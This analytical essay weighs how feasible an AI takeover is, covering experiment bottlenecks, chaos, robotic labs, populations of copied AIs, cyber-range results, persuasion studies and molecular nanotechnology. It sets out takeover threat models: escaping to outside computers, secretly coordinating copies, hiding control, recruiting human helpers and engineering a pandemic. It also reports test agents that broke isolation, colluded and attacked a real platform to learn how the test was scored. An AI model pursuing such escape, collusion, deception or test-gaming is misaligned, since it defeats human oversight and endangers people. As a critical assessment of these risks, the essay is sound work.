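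General relativity is a better example of thinking in place of testing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theory went eight years without a test on new data, until astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun in 1919. They argue that the delay didn't matter, because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit and careful thinkers could tell it was right. The eight years count from 1911, when Einstein predicted that the sun would bend starlight by half the correct amount. He corrected the prediction when he completed the theory in 1915, without new eclipse data.

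So better thinking removed a serious error before the test. But Einstein worked on a problem with unusually clean data. Astronomers had tracked Mercury for generations, and its motion follows a few equations that hold everywhere. A biologist who wants to know why a drug damages the liver may have neither comparable records nor such equations. *The Einstein Test* suggests a way to measure how much an AI can learn from old data. Researchers would give it everything people knew before a historical breakthrough, and nothing later, and see whether it makes the discovery itself.

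### How slow the world is

In the same year as Yudkowsky's story, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, that such scenarios confuse intelligence with work. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He argues that nobody can find out how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data, and the experiments to get it take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations might run faster than the real thing, but people would still have to check them against the real thing, which runs at its own speed.

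Kelly is right that simulations need checking, but some of the results needed to check them are already on record. He cited solving protein folding within hours as part of a typical thinkist fantasy. AI has since largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes, but only because thousands of people had measured such shapes over decades. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned from those measurements and can now predict the shape of a new protein without another measurement.

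*Contra EY* (2022), a LessWrong post addressed to Yudkowsky, estimates the delay. It argues that famously quick projects, such as an American jet fighter that Lockheed designed and built in 143 days, all relied on decades of earlier work. Technologies with little earlier work behind them took much longer. The airplane took 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to mass production, and mRNA vaccines took 36 years from the first synthetic mRNA. The post concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years to build the technology that would let it do without people.

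The 30 years include time when hardly anyone was working on the problem. The post counts 40 years for the atomic bomb because it starts with Einstein's 1905 paper, but physicists discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938, and the first bomb exploded less than seven years later. A commenter raises a similar objection to the post's 63 years for the submarine. Shortages of money or suitable materials caused other delays. Estimating how long an AI would need requires knowing how much of the 30 years was spent on tests that had to happen in sequence, which the post doesn't separate out.

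The post also argues that AlphaFold may not be useful for design, because the version available in 2022 gave only one fixed shape for each protein and ignored the other molecules attached to it. Later versions handle many of these combinations. Objections based on what a program can't do yet tend to become outdated sooner than those based on the time a cell takes to divide, which stays much the same.

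Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives a more useful breakdown. He lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and machines
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have more theories than experiments to choose between them
- complexity that makes some systems unpredictable
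- laws, customs and people's willingness to change
- the laws of physics

Amodei expects most of these limits to weaken over time, because intelligence can also be used to build new measuring tools and design better experiments. He estimates that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He thinks even 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years is conceivable, but he is very skeptical of 100 years in one year. The pace would be about the same in both cases, but the second is harder because experiments need a minimum number of rounds, each of which takes a minimum time, and one year may be too short for them.

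The COVID mRNA vaccines show how such a minimum works. Moderna produced its first batch 45 days after scientists read the virus's genes, but approval took nine months. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved part of those 45 days and none of the trial time. Amodei thinks two months would have been enough for approval, so much of the delay came from rules and caution. An AI that didn't care whether it hurt anyone could ignore both, but if it had to work in secret, it would probably have fewer laboratories and willing helpers.

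In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter asks how anybody can be confident that these bottlenecks have no workaround, when AI would put more intellectual work into them than civilization has ever put into any topic. Nobody can rule out workarounds for bottlenecks in general. But the argument gives no reason to expect one for any particular bottleneck, and a fast takeoff would need the AI to find it within months.

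### Limits from chaos

Some outcomes can't be predicted, however good the data are. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially, so that predictions eventually become no better than guesses. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits some abilities even for an AI with unlimited computing power. For example, detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days.

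Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out a simpler case. Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. If an observer knows the position to within a tenth of a millimeter, the uncertainty is as large as a bumper after three or four bounces. Knowing it to within the width of an atom, a million times as precisely, extends this to only 12 bounces, and quantum mechanics rules out predicting much further.

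Chaos limits prediction, but it matters less for control. Good pinball players can't predict the ball's path, but they keep it in play for a long time by watching it and reacting. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts these limits but argues that they wouldn't stop an AI from outsmarting people. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Heninger and Johnson's essay, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, adds that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Engineers already do this when they design airplane wings. Nobody can predict the turbulence around a wing in detail, but its average effects are regular enough to rely on.

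Heninger and Johnson also suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behavior unpredictable, which would make it harder to manipulate a particular person precisely and for a long time. This would hinder an AI that needed a particular guard to open a door much more than one that could approach 10,000 people and needed only a few to agree.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram describes a related limit that he calls computational irreducibility. Some systems can't be predicted by any shortcut, only by simulating every step. Unlike chaos, this still allows prediction if the computer runs faster than the system and starts with accurate data. Wolfram notes that much of science and technology has dealt with systems that do have shortcuts. Inventors can often choose to work with such systems, but doctors have to treat the body whether or not it has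 shortcuts.

### Laboratories run by AI

AI can do mathematics without a laboratory because a computer can check a finished proof. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts this with biomedicine. When answers are very easy to check, AI can produce huge numbers of candidates and keep the best, which has brought progress on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result settles only part of the question. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can reason well, but it doesn't show how many experiments that reasoning can replace.

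Laboratories in which an AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out provide more direct evidence. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) reports that such laboratories now work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, with people on call for repairs. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, researchers added language models to Eve, an older robot scientist. According to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), the combined system identified open questions about baker's yeast, proposed experiments and used the results to refine its knowledge.

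An AI can run experiments quickly and still draw the wrong conclusions from them. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, became one of the best-known examples of automated discovery. In January 2026, a published correction revised the original claims about how new the materials were and how the syntheses had turned out, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an experiment shows whether a result occurred but doesn't test the AI's explanation of why. An AI with a wrong explanation may keep succeeding until it tries something different enough.

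One experiment was reported in enough detail to work out which steps took the most time. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026), Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed each batch of mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and 29,527 mixtures, the cost of a test protein had fallen from the previous best of $698 per gram to $422.

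Reasoning replaced some of the searching. GPT-5 suggested several of the ingredients behind the previous record before it had seen that research, but finding out which combinations worked still took thousands of trials. Although the work was described as autonomous, people prepared and loaded the ingredients, changed solutions that the robots couldn't dispense accurately, and improved the DNA and the cell extract halfway through. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the results cover only one protein and one production system.

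The six rounds took six months. Each mixture had to incubate for about 20 hours, so with enough equipment to run each round's mixtures at once, the six incubations would have taken five days. The rest of the time went to things that better planning, more robots and faster deliveries could reduce, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Without it, the project would have been about 36 times as fast.

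Faster thinking alone could not make the work 100 times as fast, because that would leave less than two days for all of it. To go that fast, an AI would have to reach the same result in two rounds instead of six, or find a reliable test that took less than 20 hours. A much better model than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, might need fewer rounds, but nobody has published a comparison that shows how quickly the number of rounds falls as models improve.

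Robotic laboratories like Ginkgo's are existing technology (grade 1), and one that ran for months without people would be extended engineering (grade 2). Neither would remove the wait for experiments to finish. Six rounds of 20-hour tests fit easily into a fast takeoff, but six rounds of three-month animal studies take a year and a half, even if the AI thinks instantly.

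## What a more capable agent could do with existing technology

An AI that had to wait for laboratory results could still seek power the way people do, with money, computers, hired help and stolen passwords. This version of the third step needs no new invention, but the agent would have to use ordinary tools better, faster or in greater numbers than anyone has before.

### A population of human-level AIs

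Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He argues that AIs no more capable than skilled humans could win by outnumbering people and controlling more resources. He sets aside the question of why they would turn on people.

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky took estimates from a forecasting report by Cotra and assumed that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training it would take about 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed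 forces and roughly 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing and nothing else changed, there would be 30 million copies. Newer figures are similar in size once speed is included. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the clusters of about 2027 could run millions of copies of the model they trained, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 million people.

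But copies of one model are less useful than the same number of different people, because they have the same blind spots and may miss each other's mistakes. They also need electricity. Recent chips perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and use about a kilowatt each. At that rate, 300 million copies need 30 million chips and 30 gigawatts, about as much power as the United Kingdom uses on average. That would be very hard to hide, although Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs could hide in a small space, perhaps underground. A million copies would need 100 megawatts, the output of a small power station, and ten thousand would need about one megawatt, which could pass for an ordinary business's power use.

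Karnofsky thinks the AIs would first need a "headquarters", meaning property and computers that are safe from shutdown, because people could switch off servers once they realized what was happening. The AIs might recruit people to rent it for them, or secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to do the company's work. They could then make money, infiltrate other computers and acquire weapons until they were strong enough to act openly. If people had kept AI scarce, one escaped copy might multiply on rented computers with little competition.

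He assumes from the start that the AIs coordinate. That used to be the most speculative part of the argument, but there is now some evidence for it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done it mainly to learn how the test was scored. Coordinating briefly on a test is much easier than keeping a conspiracy secret for years, but these agents coordinated without anyone designing them to.

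### The takeover in *If Anyone Builds It*

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a more detailed story in the second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and runs it on an enormous number of chips to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable reasons partly in a form its developers can't read, and decides to escape their control. After Galvanic releases it to customers, its copies cooperate in secret, and one escapes to computers outside the company's control. It gathers money and human helpers, gains access to a laboratory, and causes a pandemic with an engineered virus that leaves many people with cancer. The survivors need AI to find treatments and robots to replace lost workers, so they hand over more and more computing power and machinery. Sable makes itself far more intelligent only after this, and then remakes the world.

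The takeover is described as not assuming atomically precise manufacturing. Most of its steps use familiar tools, although some require those tools to do much more than anyone has achieved with them.

| Step in the story | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping to other computers | 1 | Networks, rented servers and ways to break into them all exist |
| Getting money and human helpers online | 1 | People already do this without meeting |
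| Keeping many copies working on a secret plan for months | 2 | Agents coordinate now, but remain weak at very long tasks |
| Making a virus with effects chosen in advance | 2 or 3 | Genetic engineering exists, but nobody can reliably predict such effects without tests |
| Replacing lost workers with robots | 2 | Robots exist but can do only some of the work |
| Remaking the Earth and the stars | 3 | Known physics seems to allow it, but nobody knows how |

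The virus is the weakest point in the claim that no new invention is needed. Laboratories can already alter viruses, so the basic methods are grade 1, but a virus that behaves as planned on its first release would require biological knowledge that usually comes from slow experiments. Sable could avoid this problem if a cruder attack would also work, but the scenario would then need evidence that people would respond to that attack by depending on AI.

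The last row covers Chapter 9, whose technologies Yudkowsky and Soares call "all speculative, in a sense" in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* (If Anyone Builds It). They include artificial versions of the molecular factories inside cells, machines that take hydrogen out of stars, and computers powered by a whole star. The chapter also mentions quantum computers, which exist in small versions, and drones the size of insects. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics than that it would use these particular devices. All of this happens after Sable has won, so doubts about star-powered computers are not objections to the takeover. The takeover depends on whether an AI can hack, persuade, earn money and do biology well enough, and researchers have tested all four abilities.

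### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's range representing a small, weakly defended company. By December, two models had solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive research and follows much of the standard security advice. AISI spent five months building it and, unlike in its earlier ranges, did not deliberately leave a way in.

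| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models received a goal and no further help. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

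The conditions favored the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe what a customer could do with them. Zorz (2026) lists other caveats in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network had automated protection but no person or AI responding to alarms, one important defense was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and lacked real users and the cloud services most organizations rely on. But AISI notes that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human partner could have improved the results.

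*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports more moderate results from a test on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent). On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. This is an example of the threshold effects that Yudkowsky expects. An attack with many stages fails if any stage fails, so a moderate gain in skill can raise the success rate from zero to nearly 100 percent.

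OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", which means that, without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given a general goal. AISI considers its results consistent with that rating. The hacker that Yudkowsky had to imagine in 2008 is therefore now largely existing technology. A thousand attempts at $168 each would cost $168,000, which a small criminal group could afford.

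An AI that broke into a company's network would gain only what that network controls. It could steal data and money, run copies of itself or shut the company down. It couldn't operate an army, and it could keep a power station running only with the help of its staff.

### Persuasion

An AI without a body would need people to sign leases, move equipment and ignore suspicious activity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again.

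AI moved opinion by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by about eight, and professional canvassers by about seven. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. When AI argued with people who opposed a proposal, 48 percent ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent across groups of human persuaders.

AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. The experiment shows that writing more and faster is an advantage in text chats, though the advantage might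 be smaller in a meeting or between people who already trust each other. A superintelligence might also discover better arguments, but this experiment doesn't show AI doing so.

In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence. Giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than breaking the law or betraying an employer, so the result is little evidence of how many people would do either to help an AI.

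These effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The charity experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. An AI that needed long-term helpers would have to keep talking to them, which would take few resources.

Covert persuasion works far less well than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had changed opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation changed it by 21. In everyday use, people choose what to discuss with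 a chatbot and rarely choose to have their political views challenged.

This is strong evidence against an AI quietly changing the views of a whole population, but weaker evidence against recruitment. A job offer or a bribe is an open request, and an AI could contact huge numbers of people while needing only a few to agree. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that superhuman persuasion in experiments has not carried over to the real world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the technology. Simon (2026) also doubts, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, that persuasive ability easily becomes influence. Both arguments are good reasons not to assume that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything.

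People can also learn to resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that people were less susceptible after a short warning that someone may have instructed a chatbot to persuade them and to present facts selectively. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a label alone had little effect. It also found that showing people the chatbot's actual instructions reduced its persuasiveness on all 60 issues tested, but an AI that was breaking the rules would not show its instructions.

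### Paid work

An AI that could earn money could pay people to do things for it instead of having to persuade them. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. It gives them real projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

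Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do anything a person could do from a computer, and a score of 41 percent is well short of that. The gap matters less for earning money, because an AI could accept only the kinds of work it does well. But the market for such work is limited, so if 100 million copies offered their services at once, prices would collapse and most of the copies would earn less than the cost of their electricity. A large AI population would have to get money in other ways, such as trading, selling inventions or stealing, and the index measures none of these.

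### Help with biology

The gap between feared damage and experimental evidence is largest in biology. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed the tasks. A common explanation for such results is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire at the bench and seldom write down.

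*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. One of its examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemical syntheses to make explosives. His case shows that a determined person can acquire some laboratory skills alone, but it is only partial evidence about biology because living organisms are less predictable than chemicals.

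The trial is good evidence about the models it used and the people it studied, but it didn't test the takeover scenario. In that scenario, an AI far more capable than those of 2025 would probably hire trained staff or use a robotic laboratory instead of coaching beginners. It would need to know what to make, and to get it made without an employee or supplier becoming suspicious. The trial and the explosives case give us little evidence about how hard that would be.

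### Defenders with AI of their own

An AI attacker would probably face defenders who also have AI. Companies can use it to search their own software for flaws before anyone attacks, as in the Linux search. They have access to their own code, can test repairs openly, and can unplug a machine. But the attacker can choose the weakest of many targets and needs to succeed only once.

Nobody was defending Zero Energy, so it couldn't show whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. An exercise by the US cybersecurity agency CISA suggests that how people respond to alarms matters a great deal. CISA staff played the attackers and got into both organizations they tested. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that a water facility quickly noticed and shut them out, while a government organization failed to act on the warnings it received. AI could considerably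 improve this response for organizations that use it.

Karnofsky replies that a balance of power doesn't help if the defenders' AIs side with the attackers. In his scenario, the outcome depends on the strength of all AIs against that of all people. This follows from his strong assumption that AIs everywhere cooperate against people. Different companies train their models differently, and a model with its own aims might gain more by reporting a rival than by joining it. If even a few capable AIs stayed loyal to people, the others would find it much harder to plan in secret.

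A fast takeoff would weaken the defenders in another way, because their AI might be months out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy and its successor always did, so a single generation can decide whether an attack succeeds. It might matter as much in defense. If progress spreads between companies, as Hanson argues, and rivals stay close, the defenders' AI will be nearly as good as the attacker's, but if one project gets several generations ahead, the defenders may not recognize the attack.

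### Power stations, chips and physical control

The journalist Timothy B. Lee objects that intelligence isn't the same as physical control. People operate power stations, factories and weapons, so an AI that outthinks them still depends on what they let it do. He concludes that society should be careful about which machines it connects to AI.

AI depends on people to keep its hardware running as well as to leave it switched on. Data centers need electricity and cooling, and the power stations that supply them need fuel and maintenance. Chips eventually fail, and replacements come from factories that rely on specialized machines, pure chemicals and skilled workers in many countries. An AI that killed or scattered these people would destroy its own supply chain. Its computers might run for a while on solar panels or dams, but each breakdown would leave it with less working equipment.

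This is a very good objection to the idea that an AI that wants to survive would attack suddenly. It is weaker against a takeover, because an AI could depend on people and still control them. Governments depend on citizens for food and electricity, and dictators have ruled people who wanted them gone. An AI might pay workers, threaten them, or hide its control so that they believe they work for an ordinary company. Sable hides its control for most of the story, and gains more machinery because people think it is helping.

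Workers who keep the power on still have leverage if they find out and can agree to stop working. The danger Lee describes also grows as people connect more machines to AI. Karnofsky expects companies and armies to do this because it will be profitable or useful, which would give AI physical control without hacking.

### Harm, control and survival

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started with the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by considering nuclear war, disease and climate change.

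One analysis concluded that an AI would probably fail to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. The analysis found engineered disease a plausible threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and isolated communities would be hard to reach. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places near the poles. Producing much stronger greenhouse gases on an industrial scale could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to organize the production without anyone stopping it.

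The team found that to cause extinction, an AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Current evidence is relevant to the second and third requirements, since AI can break into networks and persuade people in some conditions. Nothing suggests that today's AI could keep operating without people.

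RAND's standard is deliberately extreme. An AI that killed a billion people would not meet it, nor would one that took over every government but let everyone live. The study is therefore a strong reply to the claim that a hostile AI could easily kill everyone with known tools, but it doesn't address whether one could take control. It also leaves out inventions beyond the three threats it examines, including self-replicating machines.

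Harm, control and survival without people therefore need separate grades, on the assumption that the agent itself is capable enough.

| Outcome | What the AI needs | Grade of the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Great harm | Access to some poorly protected systems, or a laboratory and skilled helpers | 1 for cyberattacks, 2 or 3 for engineered disease |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Computers safe from shutdown, and enough money, weapons or influence to overcome every rival | 2, or 3 if it needs a new kind of weapon |
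| Survival without people | Machines that can supply energy, make chips and repair one another | 2 if built over many years, 3 if built within months |

Causing harm is easiest because one success is enough and the attacker doesn't have to survive it. Gaining a decisive strategic advantage is much harder because the AI has to overcome opponents who react, many of whom will have AI too. This doesn't obviously require any new device, but the agent would have to plan over long periods and recover from surprises, and Genewein and colleagues find today's models weak at both.

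To survive without people, an AI would need robots that can replace human labor throughout the economy, including the work of repairing the robots. An AI that could win a war but not maintain a power station would have good reason to keep people alive and working until it had those robots.

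## Molecular nanotechnology, the most disputed example

If molecular nanotechnology worked, an AI could stop depending on people within months. Molecular machines could move their parts very quickly, take raw material from the air and copy themselves, so a fast-thinking AI would not have to wait years for a factory to be built. Nanotechnology therefore became the standard illustration of how a superintelligence could gain physical power, though many critics came to use it as their standard example of fantasy.

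### From proteins to molecular machines

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in a 2008 book chapter. An AI works out how proteins fold and designs some for particular jobs. It orders the ingredients online from commercial laboratories and gets somebody to mix them. The proteins form a crude machine that takes instructions from outside, much as a ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, takes instructions from genes. This machine builds a better one, and after several such stages the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

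He guessed that all this might take about a week once the AI could solve protein folding. For a mind running a million times faster than a human one, that week would feel like more than 19,000 years. He presented the route as his own invention and said a superintelligence might think of a better one.

The idea of starting with proteins is older. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology famous, opens its first chapter with a quotation that calls protein engineering the first major step toward engineering molecules in general.

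Yudkowsky later called the final product "diamondoid bacteria", a term he seems to have coined on Twitter in 2021. He meant machines about as small as bacteria that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. Nobody has made such a machine. Chemists use "diamondoid" for hydrocarbons whose carbon atoms form diamond-like cages, but advocates of nanotechnology use it for almost any very strong and stiff material.

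Several steps that were out of reach in 2008 are now routine:

| Step | Grade in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how a protein folds | 1 | AlphaFold and similar programs do this for most proteins |
| Designing a new protein | 1 for simple jobs, 2 for harder ones | Designed proteins can attach to a chosen molecule, but complex moving machines are much harder |
| Ordering ingredients and finding a helper | 1 | Companies sell custom DNA and proteins, and people take paid work online |
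| Making a protein machine that builds other materials to order | 3 | Nobody knows how to design one |
| Using it to build stronger machines in stages | 3 | Nobody has a tested design for any of the stages |

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to researchers who had achieved the first two steps. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, also counts artificial molecular machines and folded DNA structures as achievements, but still describes the molecular factory as a long-term goal.

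AlphaFold has not led to any protein machine of the kind Yudkowsky described. This doesn't refute his scenario, because his one-week timeline starts only once a superintelligence exists. But it does show that protein folding was a smaller part of the problem than the scenario might suggest. A bacterial ribosome consists of about 55 different proteins and several large RNA molecules, and predicting the shape of each part is very different from inventing a set of parts that work together.

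The week is also very short for laboratory work. Making and delivering custom DNA takes days, so the AI would have time for about one order, and nearly everything in it would have to work the first time. An AI that took six months could place about 25 orders and learn from each failure. That would still be a fast takeoff, and it would require much less foresight.

### Calculating machines before anyone can build them

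Drexler's method is exploratory engineering, calculating from known science what a machine could do before anyone can build it. The physicist Richard Feynman gave an early example in 1959. He estimated that all the books ever written contained about 10¹⁵ bits, which would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide at 100 atoms per bit. He knew 100 atoms was a safe estimate because DNA stores a bit in about 50.

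In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat Feynman's estimate as a success for this kind of reasoning. But they also report that a two-terabyte memory card holds only 1/57 as much data as he calculated, in a storage element almost five times as wide as his cube. Feynman was right about what physics allows, but engineers have not reached that density in more than 60 years of very well-funded work.

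Drexler applied the method to manufacturing in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would instead move atoms or molecules to the places where they bond. Drexler calculated what such machines could make and how well the products would work. One of his designs is a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in a hemoglobin molecule. Others include computers that work by sliding tiny diamond rods and factories that could double in number every hour.

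He chose designs that were easy to analyze over designs that would perform best. Sliding rods are a poor way to compute, but in 1992 he could calculate their behavior more reliably than that of molecular electronics. He also assumed that a single hit from radiation would disable a machine. Some of his estimates turned out to be very cautious. He had sketched a robotic arm that needed millions of atoms, and a later design for a similar arm needed only 2,596.

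This caution applies to how the machines would perform once they existed, not to how hard they would be to build. *Nanosystems* says much less about how to make the first one. Robert Freitas, who designs hypothetical medical nanomachines, was also cautious about performance when he designed an artificial red blood cell in 1998, but nobody can make it. The design is a diamond or sapphire-like pressure tank one micron wide. He calculated that the material could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, but he filled the tank to only 1,000 to leave a large safety margin. It would still deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red blood cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours.

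The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of American nanotechnology research, came to a similar judgment about the whole field. Its committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that the structures he described required tools that did not exist. Calculating that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to make it. The committee also concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of such manufacturing.

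It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of rockets in space and to modern studies of space elevators. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. By either comparison, *Nanosystems* belongs in grade 3, but how long it will stay there is uncertain.

### What cells prove

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for molecular machines mainly on biology, and it goes roughly as follows:

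1. Cells contain molecular machines, including factories that follow instructions and copy themselves.
2. Evolution designed these machines, and it is a very limited designer.
3. Its main building material, protein, is weak.
4. A better designer with better materials could therefore build better machines.

The evidence for the first premise is overwhelming. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, walks along fibers at up to 200 steps a second. Algae a few thousandths of a millimeter wide use sunlight to build copies of themselves, and many strains double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes can build any protein they receive instructions for.

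The second premise is also well supported. A new gene that raises reproductive success by three percent, a large advantage, takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution can't plan ahead, so each change usually has to be useful by itself. In giraffes, one nerve runs from the brain down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up to the throat. It is about 15 feet long because giraffes inherited its path from fish, in which it was short. An engineer could reroute the nerve in a drawing, but evolution would need several simultaneous changes, none of which would help without the others.

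The third premise is that weak forces hold proteins in shape. The bonds along a protein's chain are strong, but the forces that keep the chain folded are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this weakness makes proteins easier to evolve, because a small mutation is more likely to produce a slightly different protein that still works. A designer who doesn't rely on mutations could use stronger materials.

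Human engineering already surpasses biology in many ways. Airplanes carry about ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds, and transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. But neither can copy itself, and transistors have to be made in some of the most complicated factories in the world. Engineers have improved on single abilities of living things by giving up self-copying and self-repair, the abilities that matter most here. These examples therefore make better molecular machines very plausible, but they give weaker support to machines that are stronger than cells and also copy themselves as independently as cells do.

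Yudkowsky and Soares concede that even if a machine is possible, an early superintelligence might not be able to build it. Their "best guess" is that it could, because they see the engineering as mostly a thinking problem and don't expect the tests to take very long. Biology provides no evidence for this guess. They point out that a thousand designs can fail and only one has to work, which is a good reason to believe that a working design exists. But the failures affect how long the work takes, because somebody has to discover each one.

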